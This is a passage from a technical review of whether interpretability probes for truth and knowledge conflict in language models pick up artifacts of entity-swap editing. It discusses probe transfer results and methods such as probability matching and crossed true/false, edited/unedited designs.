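Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model registers the conflict in its middle layers, and the layer profile gives this some support. A probe that only detected unusual words might be expected to work early, because information about which words a text contains is available from the first layer. A probe that needs the model to recall a fact and compare it with the passage should work later, as this one does.

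But this probe reads the last token, which can't carry any cue from the passage until attention brings information over from earlier tokens. The prompts share a format, so the last token is presumably the same in all of them. Rough information about the passage's words could reach it within a few layers. Chance accuracy up to about layer 8 is therefore evidence against a purely lexical cue, but weaker evidence than it would be if the probe read the swapped name itself.

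The profile doesn't help separate conflict from surprise. To register "Taiwan" as unexpected, a model has to compare it with what it predicted, and it computes that prediction over many layers at the previous token. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the comparison probably can't happen until the prediction has formed. Incoherence also takes some processing to detect, since the model has to connect London with a monument mentioned several words later. Both signals could well peak at layer 14.

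Zhao and colleagues also repeated the experiment in Llama 2 7B with Xie and colleagues' generated passages and found a similar peak around layers 13 and 14. Those passages contain no leftovers from a swap, so leftovers can't be the only thing such probes detect. But they differ from the agreeing passages in length and reading difficulty, and a probe could use either.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a second kind of probe, using only prompts with conflicting passages, to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. Its performance peaked later, at about layer 16 or 17. Because every passage conflicts with the model's memory, this probe can't separate the classes by detecting whether a passage was edited. It could still use how odd the edit is, because models tend to answer from memory when the substitute is obscure or of the wrong type.

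### Moving a conflict probe to other text

A probe that detects conflict with the model's knowledge should also respond to false answers that weren't created by editing a passage. *Analyzing the Correlation* tested this by applying the NQ-Swap probes to Llama 3 8B as it read questions with answers from other models, some of them hallucinated. The AUROC stayed close to 0.5. Accuracy dropped most between layers 15 and 25, where the probes had been good at detecting conflicts.

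The reverse transfer also failed. A classifier trained on Falcon-7B's output scores to detect the model's own wrong answers to trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.655 on that task but only 0.517 on NQ-Swap.

If the NQ-Swap probes detect edits, they should fail in this way, but the failures could have other causes. The new prompts contained a question and an answer but no passage, a large change for probes fitted to prompts with passages. One dataset, HaluBench, supplies a passage with each question, but the prompts left it out. Some answers labeled as hallucinations may therefore have been unsupported by the passage without being false. With no passage in the prompt, a wrong answer also conflicts with nothing if Llama 3 8B has learned the same error.

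Yen tested a different transfer, and the results at first look much better. They changed a year in biographies of well-known people, then asked the model to split each biography into separate claims and correct anything it knew to be wrong. Of the claims that mentioned the year, 108 restored the original and 62 copied the altered one. At the last layer, the NQ-Swap probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.98.

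However, random directions in the activations also scored very high or very low on this comparison, with 95% of them falling between 0.09 and 0.91. The probe's score depended heavily on the layer and was only 0.53 at layer 22. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and only under two of three ways of drawing them.

Even taken at face value, 0.98 would be an odd result for a falsehood detector, because the probe gave higher conflict scores to the *restored* years, which are usually the true ones. That pattern would fit a probe that responds when a claim disagrees with the text before it.

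Steering provides the best evidence that conflict has its own signal. Lou and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activations for a question alone and for the same question after a conflicting passage, then added this direction to the activations or subtracted it while the model answered. On NQ-Swap, steering Llama 3.1 8B one way raised the share of memory-based answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, and steering it the other way raised the share of passage-based answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. Directions computed from agreeing or irrelevant passages had weaker effects.

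The same direction improved performance on tasks that required models to follow written rules or use a long conversation history, which is hard to explain if it represented only strange names. But the conflicting passages were also the edited ones, so comparing them with agreeing passages doesn't remove the effect of the edit. A direction can also carry several kinds of information, only some of which affect the answer.

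Other attempts to transfer conflict probes between domains have had mixed results. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, and on computer code. It concludes that language models don't strongly encode a general notion of conflict in linear form, although larger models showed more evidence of one. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports that a probe trained on original and deliberately altered facts generalized well to retrieved text. This would count as evidence against edit detection only if the conflicting test texts had not come from similar alterations.

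### Edits compared with a model's own errors

*Natural errors* are errors a model makes by itself while doing a task. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn that success on constructed errors need not carry over to natural ones, because constructed errors may reflect the procedure that produced them. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) measured how much success carries over. They had Llama 2 13B do three writing tasks and also collected edited examples for each task.

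| Task | What the model had to write | Source of the edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| News | A summary of an article from CNN or the Daily Mail | People altered human-written summaries so that the article no longer supported them |
| Dialogue | The next turn of a conversation, based on a given sentence of knowledge | ChatGPT altered the given sentence, the researchers fixed its failed attempts, and the reply stayed as it was |
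| Restaurants | A description based on a list of attributes, such as price and location | The researchers removed random attributes or replaced them with others from the dataset, and the description stayed as it was |

Three annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the model's responses. They found at least one error in 28% of the news summaries, 70% of the dialogue turns and 54% of the restaurant descriptions. In the edited sets, half the examples contained an error.

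The probe combined classifiers from every layer, each able to use all the tokens in the response. CH-Wang and colleagues scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged responses that contain an error and the share of responses with errors that the probe flags. Unlike AUROC, F1 has no fixed value for guessing. Flagging every response gives a high F1 if errors are common, so the researchers also report the best F1 a biased coin flip could achieve.

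| Trained on | Tested on | News | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Natural errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Edits | Natural errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| (Tuned coin) | Natural errors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Edits | Edits | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural errors | Edits | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| (Flagging everything) | Edits | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row is calculated from the fact that half of the edited examples contain errors.

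On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on edits detected other edits almost perfectly but detected natural errors no better than a coin flip. Those errors were detectable, since a probe trained on natural errors scored 0.90. The probe trained on edits beat the coin flip by only 0.04 on dialogue, but on news it scored 0.66 against the coin flip's 0.43.

Probability may account for most of that news result. CH-Wang and colleagues also tried flagging responses by the average log probability the model gave their tokens, which requires no training on activations. This method scored 0.64 on news, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.72 on restaurants, nearly the same as the probe trained on edits. Two methods can reach similar scores by flagging different responses, so the match doesn't prove that the probe tracked probability. But training on edits gave little advantage over measuring probability directly.

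Probes also transferred better in one direction than the other. On dialogue and restaurants, probes trained on natural errors detected edits very well (0.90 and 0.94), while probes trained on edits did much worse on natural errors. This would happen if edited examples contained the same signal as natural errors plus an easier one. A probe trained on natural errors would learn the shared signal, which is enough to detect both, while a probe trained on edits could rely on the easier signal, which natural errors lack. The difference-of-means probe in the toy model also does much worse when only truth varies.

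### Other explanations for the drop

Some of the gap may come from the probe's threshold for flagging an error. If a new kind of text raises all of a probe's scores, the probe may flag everything, even if it still ranks the bad responses above the good ones. Flagging every restaurant description would give an F1 of about 0.70, so a probe that scores 0.71 could in principle still rank the descriptions reasonably well. An AUROC would show whether it does, but CH-Wang and colleagues report only F1.

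For the dialogue and restaurant data, the researchers edited the source, so no response contains an inserted name that could look odd on its own. Any cue must come from the source or from how the response relates to it. One example describes a pub called Clowns, near The Sorrento. An edit removed the attribute saying that Clowns is a pub, which left a shorter list. About half the restaurant edits remove attributes in this way, so a probe could partly succeed by detecting short lists. Short lists are also an artifact of editing, but a different kind from those created by swapping names.

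The news scores are the hardest to interpret. The probe with an F1 of 0.17 found only about a tenth of the altered summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the score may reflect different rules for what counts as an error, because the edited summaries came from an existing dataset with its own instructions. The edited news set was also less than half the size of the natural one, which put probes trained on it at a disadvantage.

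Probes also fail to transfer when no edits are involved, which is the most important complication. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on natural errors from one task and tested them on natural errors from another.

| Tested on natural errors in | Trained on edits from the same task | Trained on natural errors from another task |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.66 | 0.67 (dialogue), 0.65 (restaurants) |
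| Dialogue | 0.83 | 0.84 (news), 0.81 (restaurants) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.71 (dialogue), 0.06 (news) |

Changing the task hurt performance at least as much as changing from edits to natural errors, though the cross-task probes had less training data, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that each probe may have learned quirks of its dataset, or that there may be no consistent signal of unsupported text. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports the same problem more widely, with both linear probes and more elaborate detectors performing close to random outside their training distribution. A probe trained on edits that fails on natural errors might therefore be detecting edits, or it might just be failing to generalize, as probes often do.

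CH-Wang and colleagues fed Llama 2 13B's responses to the 7B and 70B versions and found no significant difference in how well probes on those models detected the errors. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on one model's output work on other models' output. So edits probably differ from natural errors in some way besides not being the model's own writing. However, *HACK* (2025) found that a probe trained on data not tailored to a model was worse at detecting that model's own hallucinations.

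None of the three tasks measures whether a statement is true in the world. In one dialogue, the given sentence originally called Elvis Presley one of the most significant cultural icons of the 20th century, and the edit changed this to one of the least well-known musicians. The reply still described him as one of the century's most famous musicians. That is true, but it counts as an error because it contradicts the edited sentence, so a perfect truth probe would get this example wrong.

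Training on inserted errors can also work. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes language models fine-tuned to find false claims that another model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. One of these detectors caught all 20 errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 real reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if the rate is per review. These detectors read the text, not another model's activations, so the result shows only that inserted errors can resemble real ones closely enough to be useful for training.

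A probe's score may depend as much on how obvious the errors are as on who made them. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a linear probe for unsupported text had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two news datasets. It scored 0.75 on a third dataset, whose contradictions mostly depend on logic rather than conspicuous wording.

### The closest comparison for truth

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to testing a truth probe on both edited and natural falsehoods. It repeats a 2023 experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who made most of their false statements by random substitution in templates. Examples include the claims that hydrogen's atomic number is 34 and that zebras fly. The probe was a small neural network that read the last token of each statement, and the researchers always tested it on a topic left out of training.

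At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the probe was 83% accurate on average. Servedio and colleagues then tested it on new false statements that the model found about as probable as the true ones, and accuracy fell to 74%. The drop was largest for statements about animals, from 79% to 58%. Retraining the probe on the new statements raised the average only to 77%. The original false statements were evidently easier to classify, and their implausibility is a likely reason. But the new set was also smaller and included only facts whose true version the model found fairly probable, so the two sets differ in more than plausibility.

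For natural falsehoods, they first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's test on 245 sentences that the model OPT-6.7B had written itself. The probe, trained on the template statements, had an AUROC of 0.77 at the last layer. Its accuracy there was 64%, the same as on the template statements, and rose to 73% with a tuned cutoff. A probe trained mostly on substitutions can therefore generalize to a model's own errors, at least in this small sample.

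The tuned cutoff averaged 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 would normally divide false from true, so the probe gave many of the false sentences high truth scores. This would be expected if the score partly measures how unusual a statement is for the model, because sentences the model generated itself are rarely unusual for it, even when they are false. Differences in topic or style could also have shifted the scores.

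Their second natural test was much harder. They asked each model the same trivia questions ten times and kept those it answered correctly about half the time, which gave both true and false answers to each question. This time they trained and tested the probe on such answers. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy was only 59% at layer 16 and lower at the other layers they tested.

Servedio and colleagues present this as a failure to generalize to model-generated text. But the training data contained no edits, so the low score can't come from a probe that learned to detect them. Activations may carry much less information about truth than results on template statements suggested. Alternatively, the questions may have been unusually difficult, and a model that gives a different answer each time may not have a settled belief for a probe to find. To separate these explanations, researchers would need edited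 and natural falsehoods about the same facts, with the model equally confident about those facts in both sets.

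## Making edited passages as natural as the originals

Researchers can make edited passages more natural by choosing a better replacement, changing the details that depend on it, having a language model rewrite the whole passage, or keeping only passages whose probabilities match. Each method removes some traces of editing, but most also leave or create others.

### Choosing a better replacement

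*Faithfulness-QA* is a dataset of 99,094 passages edited by automatic same-type substitution, meant for training models to answer from a passage instead of from memory. It sorts entities into eight types, while Longpre and colleagues used five. Cities and countries are separate from rivers and mountains, and the number type covers only plain counts, so errors like "1000 sq metres farmers" should no longer occur.

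1. Collect 76,953 distinct entities, with their types, from the paragraphs of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.
2. For each question in SQuAD and TriviaQA, find the entity in the passage that matches the answer.
3. Draw a replacement of the same type, trying up to five times to find one between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original in characters.
4. Replace every occurrence of the old name, ignoring capitalization.
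5. Discard the result if the new name was already in the passage, if the old one appeared more than ten times, or if the text fails one of four simpler checks.

About 57% of the questions were kept. The paper reports that 200 randomly chosen passages all passed an audit, but the audit only checked that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed, and its length was similar. Nobody measured how natural the passages were, so there is no error rate to compare with the 13% of broken swaps that a hand check found in another dataset.

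The paper's examples suggest that the rate isn't zero. In one, the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. In another, the answer is supposed to change from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the modified passage, as printed, still calls the rufiyaa the currency of the Maldives. Both examples come from TriviaQA, while the audit sampled only SQuAD.

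Stricter matching would help with some of this:

| Property to match | Procedure | Trace it removes | Trace it leaves or creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer type | Replace Chicago only with another city in Illinois | Wrong types, and clashes such as "Amritsar, Illinois" | Fewer candidates, and more swaps that are true by accident |
| Popularity | Draw the new name from the same range of Wikipedia page views as the old one | Differences in rarity | Poor fit, since a famous name can still be out of place |
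| Token length | Require the same number of tokens, counted with the probed model's own tokenizer | Shifts in the position of later tokens | Everything else about the name |

*Faithfulness-QA* matches length only loosely. It could replace "Germany" with "Papua New Guinea", which is more than twice as long. It doesn't match popularity at all. Its list contains each entity once, so if the program draws evenly from the list, it is as likely to pick a name that appears in only one paragraph as it is to pick "United States". The substitutes will then tend to be rarer than the originals.

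### Answers that are right at another date

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, point out that a question can have several valid answers, depending on how people read it or when they ask it. A conflict can therefore arise without anyone inventing a wrong answer. But their own substitutions are random. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they changed "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to "the 1936 Bills won the AFC East". The replacement is also a year, but the team didn't exist until 1960.

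A substitute such as 1993 would be much more natural, because the Bills did win the division that year and people have written about it in similar words. But the edited sentence would then be true. It would be wrong only as an answer to when they *last* won, so labeling the passage "false" would be a mistake.

The passage is false only if something in it rules out the other date. In the war passage, "Japan" would work as the substituted name. The United States declared war on Japan in 1941, so the name fits well after "declared war on", and "April 6, 1917" makes the claim false. This moves much of the surprise from the name to the date but doesn't eliminate it.

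Chen and colleagues also made edits that insert no entity, changing "won" to "did not win", "might win", "will win" or "lost". "The 1995 Bills lost the AFC East" has no rare name or type mismatch, though the rest of an article about a winning season would still contradict it. "Did not win" creates a new cue if the word "not" appears only in false passages. "Might win" removes support for the original answer, which was enough for their purposes, but it doesn't make the passage clearly false, as a truth probe requires.

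### Changing everything that depends on the name

To keep their MemoReason documents consistent, Tighidet and colleagues label each replaceable piece of text with an entity and one of its attributes. A person can have 15 attributes, including first and last names, age, nationality, title, five pronoun forms, and relationships to other people. The program changes all of them together, so when Mary Quant replaces a man, "his" becomes "her".

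Rules keep the replacements consistent with one another. For example, if a text says that a boy is two years older than his sister, their new ages must differ by whatever number replaces "two". Claude Opus 4.6 proposes invented names in numbered sets, so that the third version of a country's name matches the third version of its adjective. A solver then chooses numbers and dates that satisfy the rules and stay fairly close to the real values.

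Some phrases, such as "the greatest sprinter", identify a real person even after the name has changed. Annotators make these phrases less specific where they can, because otherwise the passage would pair an unfamiliar name with a fact the model associates with someone else.

These steps would remove most of the leftovers in the passage where Millard Fillmore replaced Abraham Lincoln. But MemoReason's new entities are all invented, and the researchers search Wikipedia and the web to make sure that none exists. A model has no stored facts about Velanthor, an invented place in one of the documents, so the name doesn't clash with the rest of the passage, and the passage doesn't contradict anything the model knows. The passage also isn't false in the way the "Taiwan" passage is, because it makes no claim about a real place. Such passages suit a study of reasoning, but they give a truth probe nothing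 to detect.

The invented names are also a cue. Under the prompt, they must be pronounceable but clearly made up, with no ordinary first names or surnames. A probe could easily tell "Tarvien Molquesp" from a real politician's name without using the rest of the passage. Unfamiliar entities affect models even when every rule holds. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested did 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the entities.

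Replacing only some of the entities restores the conflict, but it is uncertain how much this lowers accuracy. Even at its lowest, accuracy on partly replaced documents was less than one point below accuracy on fully invented ones, and in one of the seven models there was hardly any difference. Tighidet and colleagues don't treat the difference as statistically established.

Using real entities throughout causes a different problem. Suppose a researcher replaces Lincoln with Fillmore and then corrects the details one at a time. The son becomes Millard Powers Fillmore, and the year of taking office becomes 1850. If she keeps going, she will end up with a true passage about Fillmore. To keep the passage false, she has to leave in something wrong about him, such as that he issued the Emancipation Proclamation. A model trained on historical text will assign that claim a low probability, however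 consistent the rest is. Her best option is to choose a false claim that few other details depend on. For instance, she could move Fillmore's birthplace to Ohio without having to change anything in an account of his presidency.

### Having a language model write the passage

Xie and colleagues avoided leftovers by having ChatGPT write their false passages. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), which studies how to train models to rely on a supplied passage, uses a similar procedure to make 29,000 examples. The researchers reverse the answers to true-or-false questions. For other questions, they give GPT-4o the question and the right answer and ask for a plausible wrong one. In the same chat, GPT-4o then writes a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words that supports the wrong answer without mentioning the right one.

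GPT-4o validates each example in a new chat. It receives the question, the passage and both answers, and has to pick the answer that the passage supports, whether or not that answer is correct. The researchers keep the example only if GPT-4o picks the wrong answer. The pass rate was 95.5% for true-or-false questions and 97.9% for the others. These rates show how often GPT-4o judged that the passage supported the "wrong" answer, but not whether the passage is natural or the answer is actually wrong.

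The passages should have few leftovers, because GPT-4o writes each one around its answer. But the original passages come from Wikipedia, so GPT-4o wrote all the false passages and none of the true ones. A probe trained on the two sets could learn GPT-4o's style. The prompt adds other cues by fixing the length, requiring the text to be as convincing as possible, and banning openings such as "According to". The false label now coincides with GPT-4o's authorship instead of with editing, which is no improvement if the aim is to identify a truth signal.

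The paper's results illustrate the difficulty. Training on the original passages gave an average score of 59.2 across 11 datasets, compared with 53.6 for the false passages and 49.1 for passages about made-up entities. The paper attributes the differences to how well the training data agree with what the model already knows. That may be right, but GPT-4o wrote the passages in both of the lower-scoring sets, so style could also have contributed.

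To remove this cue, researchers need to generate the true and false passages with the same model and the same prompt. They could ask for "a 100-word encyclopedia passage supporting this answer", filling in the right answer for one and the wrong answer for the other. The prompt shouldn't contain words such as "wrong" or "fictional", since a model may write differently when told to deceive. The conversation before the request should match too. If GPT-4o writes the false passage in a chat where it has just invented the wrong answer, it shouldn't write the true one in an empty chat. Any filter has to apply to both sets, or the remaining passages will differ in whatever the filter selects for.

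True and false passages generated with the same prompt can still differ in detail, because the generator has usually learned which answer is right. It can support a true answer with real names and dates, but it has to make them up for a false one. The true passages may therefore contain details that also appeared in the probed model's training data, and the false ones may be vaguer.

### Grading how plausible the conflict is

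In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) avoid generating passages for part of their data. They start with existing datasets in which a question has at least two acceptable answers, each with its own passage. They ask the model under study about each answer in several wordings, and keep the question only if the model consistently accepts one answer and rejects the other. The passage for the accepted answer becomes the "no contradiction" version, and the passage for the rejected answer becomes the "high plausibility" contradiction.

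For a "low plausibility" contradiction, GPT-4o rewrites the first passage to support something absurd. One question is about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model believes that boulders made them, a passage attributing the grooves to an alien dance party would be a low-plausibility contradiction, while Mars's gravity would be a plausible alternative.

Two language models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, then answer each question from its passage. Sun and colleagues keep an item only if both give the intended answer. People also checked 30 items from each of the OLMo, Mistral and Qwen test sets, and every item passed. The final datasets range from 177 questions for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2 because the models differ in what they consistently believe.

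The comparison between agreeing passages and plausible contradictions is unusually well controlled. Both kinds come from the same source datasets, and a passage that contradicts one model may agree with another, so the passage's style alone can't determine its label for every model. But either answer may be acceptable, so these labels suit a probe for conflict with parametric knowledge but would be misleading for a truth probe.

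When a passage contradicts what a model knows, its plausibility can greatly affect the model's accuracy. When GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. But GPT-4o wrote the implausible passages and not the others, so the passages differ in authorship as well as plausibility. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that models used as editors can introduce artifacts.

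Length needs its own control. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4o add explanations to the plausible contradictions, which made them longer. For comparison, they repeated the unexplained passage until it was about the same length. When the task was to answer from the passage, repetition helped about as much as the explanations, or more. Without that control, they could have credited the explanations with an effect that repetition alone can produce.

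### Matching on probability

Even carefully written true and false passages may differ in their probability under a language model. Researchers can remove this difference by discarding passages until surprisal no longer predicts the label.

1. Run the model that will be probed over every passage and record the surprisal of the answer's first mention.
2. Sort the passages into narrow bins by surprisal.
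3. In each bin, count the true and false passages, and randomly discard from the larger group until the two are equal.
4. Train a classifier on surprisal alone and test it on held-out passages. If its AUROC is clearly above 0.5, use narrower bins.
5. Repeat the procedure with bins that also take account of the surprisal of the text *after* the name, where a clash would appear.

Here is an example for the first four steps, with invented counts:

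| Surprisal of the name | True passages | False passages | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 to 4 | 300 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 to 6 | 150 | 200 | 150 |
| 6 to 8 | 40 | 300 | 40 |
| Over 8 | 10 | 400 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 |

Before matching, the bins alone separate true from false with an AUROC of 0.92, counting ties as half. After matching, the AUROC is 0.5. Matching the whole distribution, not just the average, is important. If each false name were either very expected or very unexpected, the averages could agree while a nonlinear probe still separated the groups.

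Pairing discards fewer passages. For each original, the researcher tries a few hundred substitutes and keeps the one whose surprisal is closest to that of the real answer. The two passages in a pair then share a topic and nearly all their wording. But the substitutes to which a model assigns the highest probability are also the most likely to be true. A search for a match for "Germany" might well return "Austria-Hungary", so someone has to check that the substitute makes the passage false.

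Neither method removes cues that probability misses, such as the type mismatch in the parking ticket from "the brake".

### Fitting a probe against probability

In their study of grammar, Li and Kim made probability misleading rather than just uninformative. They fitted difference-of-means probes using grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%. They then tested the probes on ordinary datasets, where grammatical sentences tend to be more probable. A probe that had learned only probability would do badly there, because it would have learned to associate low probability with grammaticality.

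Across 25 models, average accuracy changed by between −3.19 and +6.12 percentage points compared with probes fitted on an ordinary sample. When Li and Kim instead chose sentences so that probability helped, the change was between −2.61 and +1.53 points. Except in the smallest models, probes trained on the reversed data still succeeded on nearly every dataset where the ordinary probe had succeeded.

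This is good evidence that the probes were not relying mainly on sentence probability. The loss isn't negligible, though, because accuracy was modest to begin with. Successful English probes in the five strongest models averaged about 67%, where guessing gives 50%. The test also reversed the probability of whole sentences, which depends on their length and on how common their words are. A long sentence full of rare words can be improbable without containing any error, so the reversal may have done little to change how improbable the wrong words themselves were, which is the main concern with a swapped name.

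Li and Kim also tried removing unwanted information from the probe after fitting it. If $\theta$ is the grammaticality direction and $\phi$ is a direction for something else, such as plausibility, they compute

$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi$$

which subtracts the part of $\theta$ that lies along $\phi$. Subtracting directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties left accuracy almost unchanged. Subtracting the average direction from other grammaticality probes made the probes fail, which confirms that the method can remove a signal. A researcher could do the same to a truth probe with a direction learned from likely and unlikely text. If truth and probability share part of their direction in the model, however, the subtraction will remove some of the truth signal too.

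### The facts that survive matching

Li and Kim could find many improbable grammatical sentences because grammar accounts for only part of a sentence's probability. Truth may be harder to separate from probability. In Marks and Tegmark's plain translation statements, the two were so strongly correlated that there would be few improbable truths or probable falsehoods to choose from.

Matching changes which facts remain. In the example with bins, it kept 300 true passages, and 200 of them came from the fifth with the highest surprisal. It kept only 20 of the 500 true passages with the most predictable answers. Among the false passages, it kept all 100 with the lowest surprisal, but only 50 of the 700 with a surprisal above 6.

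Many of the discarded falsehoods were improbable *because* they were false. A model that has learned who fought whom in 1917 will give "Taiwan" a low probability, so low probability partly reflects the knowledge that a truth probe is supposed to find. Perfect matching removes much of the evidence of this knowledge along with the artifact, and it favors obscure facts, surprising truths and popular misconceptions.

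A probe that fails on matched passages may therefore have been relying on probability, or the model may not have learned those facts. Either could explain the drop in accuracy that Servedio and colleagues found on more probable falsehoods. Asking the model each question without a passage helps distinguish the two explanations, but keeping only the questions it answers correctly makes the matched set even smaller.

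Negated statements like Marks and Tegmark's can keep familiar facts in the dataset. A model could easily know that the United States did not declare war on Taiwan in 1917, even though the sentence is improbable. Negating true and false claims in equal numbers keeps the word "not" from becoming a cue to whether a statement is true.

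## Editing true and false passages alike

Researchers can also leave the traces of editing in place but stop them from predicting the label, by editing true passages as well as false ones and including false passages that nobody edited. In this *crossed design*, if the four combinations of true or false and edited or unedited are equally common, an edited passage is as likely to be true as false. Marks and Tegmark used the same idea to separate truth from the probability of the text when they added negated statements. For deception, Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on prompts that call for lies as well as prompts that call for the truth.

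One fact can provide examples of all four combinations of true or false and edited or unedited. In an invented example, an encyclopedia names Australia's capital correctly and a traveler's blog makes a common mistake about it.

| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| True | Encyclopedia: "Australia became a federation in 1901. Its capital is Canberra." | Corrected blog: "Australia is a long flight from anywhere. Its capital is Canberra." |
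| False | Blog: "Australia is a long flight from anywhere. Its capital is Sydney." | Altered encyclopedia: "Australia became a federation in 1901. Its capital is Sydney." |

Each source supplies one true passage and one false one, so its style doesn't predict truth. The city named in the passage still does, because both true passages name Canberra. Adding four passages about Australia's largest city, where "Sydney" is right and "Canberra" is wrong, removes that cue too.

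*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the closest existing study, fills only three of the four cells. It tested systems that judge whether a set of passages contains everything needed to answer a question. For example, one passage might name a film's director and another might give the director's birthplace. Changing the director's name in only the second passage breaks the chain, while changing it in both leaves an edited but intact chain. The missing cell is a broken chain with no edit, which Han and colleagues argue nobody can make.

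On 2,276 questions from HotpotQA, Han and colleagues' logistic probe on Qwen3.8-27B ranked the original above the broken set 99.5% of the time. It ranked the intact edited set above the broken one only 69% of the time, and the original above the intact edited set 93% of the time. The probe therefore responded more to the edit than to the break. But the experiment had no unedited passages with a broken chain, so Han and colleagues can't say how the probe would respond to them. Truth is easier to study in this respect because researchers can use false passages that people have already written.

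### Edits that keep a passage true

Substituting an alias is the simplest way to edit a passage while keeping it true, but even this can disturb a model. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 third answers that their model gave after alias edits. In 40% of them, the model had given the original answer in a form that strict matching missed. In another 27.5% it had picked an unrelated phrase from the passage, and in 15% it had invented an answer. Third answers followed at least 15% of alias edits, so if those shares hold generally, at least about 9% of the edits really changed the answer. A low probe score for a false edited passage could partly reflect the same kind of disturbance, which researchers can measure only if they edit true passages too.

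Paraphrases change more of the wording without inserting a new name. A language model usually writes them. When it does, the same model should also write the false edits, so that the true and false edits don't differ in authorship.

A correction replaces the wrong answer in a false passage with the right one, and it can leave the same kinds of clash as an ordinary swap. If the blog had praised the capital's opera house, the corrected version would place the opera house in Canberra. Such a clash helps to balance the cells, but it also puts a false detail in a passage labeled true, so it is safer to choose passages with few details that depend on the name.

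In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and extracted sentences whose facts editors had changed, which gave them 96,124 question-answer pairs. The newer version of each sentence is edited and true, while the older version is now false, which reverses the usual link between editing and falsehood. The screening model that separated factual changes from rewording was 96.8% accurate, so a few sentence pairs may not differ in truth.

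A swap can also turn one true statement into another, as when 1993 replaces 1995 in the sentence about the Bills. Similarly, "Ringo Starr was a member of the Beatles" stays true if George Harrison replaces Starr. The new name refers to a different entity, as it does in a false swap. This works only for questions with several right answers, and the rest of the passage must be true of both the original answer and its replacement.

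### Matching the amount of editing

If the false passages contain more edits than the true ones, the number of edits still predicts the label. A September 2026 study of text evaluation, *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is a good model for avoiding this. The researchers wanted to know whether measures of text quality respond to incoherence or to any rewriting. They had a language model rewrite one, two or three sentences in each of 500 passages. Some rewrites introduced an error, such as a contradiction, and others were harmless paraphrases. The same model wrote both kinds and left the other sentences unchanged. The researchers then checked that the share of changed sentences was the same for both kinds at each level of rewriting.

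MAUVE, a widely used measure, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Using features from GPT-2, it scored contradictions at 27.6 and harmless paraphrases at 27.3, in units of its normal variation between samples of human text. Without the paraphrases for comparison, 27.6 would have looked like strong sensitivity to contradiction. Liu and colleagues propose a measure that scored contradictions at 84.3 and paraphrases at 6.0. They acknowledge that no harmless edit can match a contradiction in every respect, because a contradiction has to change what the passage says.

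For swapped names, the equivalent is to replace the same number of mentions, at similar positions, with names of similar length. Han and colleagues altered two passages in each intact edited set but only one in each broken set. On 122 questions from another dataset, MuSiQue, the logistic probe ranked the intact set above the broken one only 30% of the time. When they altered a second passage in the broken sets, the figure rose to 68%. The extra edit may also have made those passages read less naturally, so the number of edits alone may not explain the reversal.

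### False passages that nobody edited

Naturally false text is easy to find but differs from true text in more than truth. Wikipedia's errors are one source. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) sampled 700 facts and confirmed that 23 (3.3%) contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. They also built a dataset containing 331 such facts. A contradiction shows only that at least one of the two statements is wrong, so someone has to find out which. In one case, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a dukedom in 1515, but a table in another article dates its creation to 1492, the year he was born.

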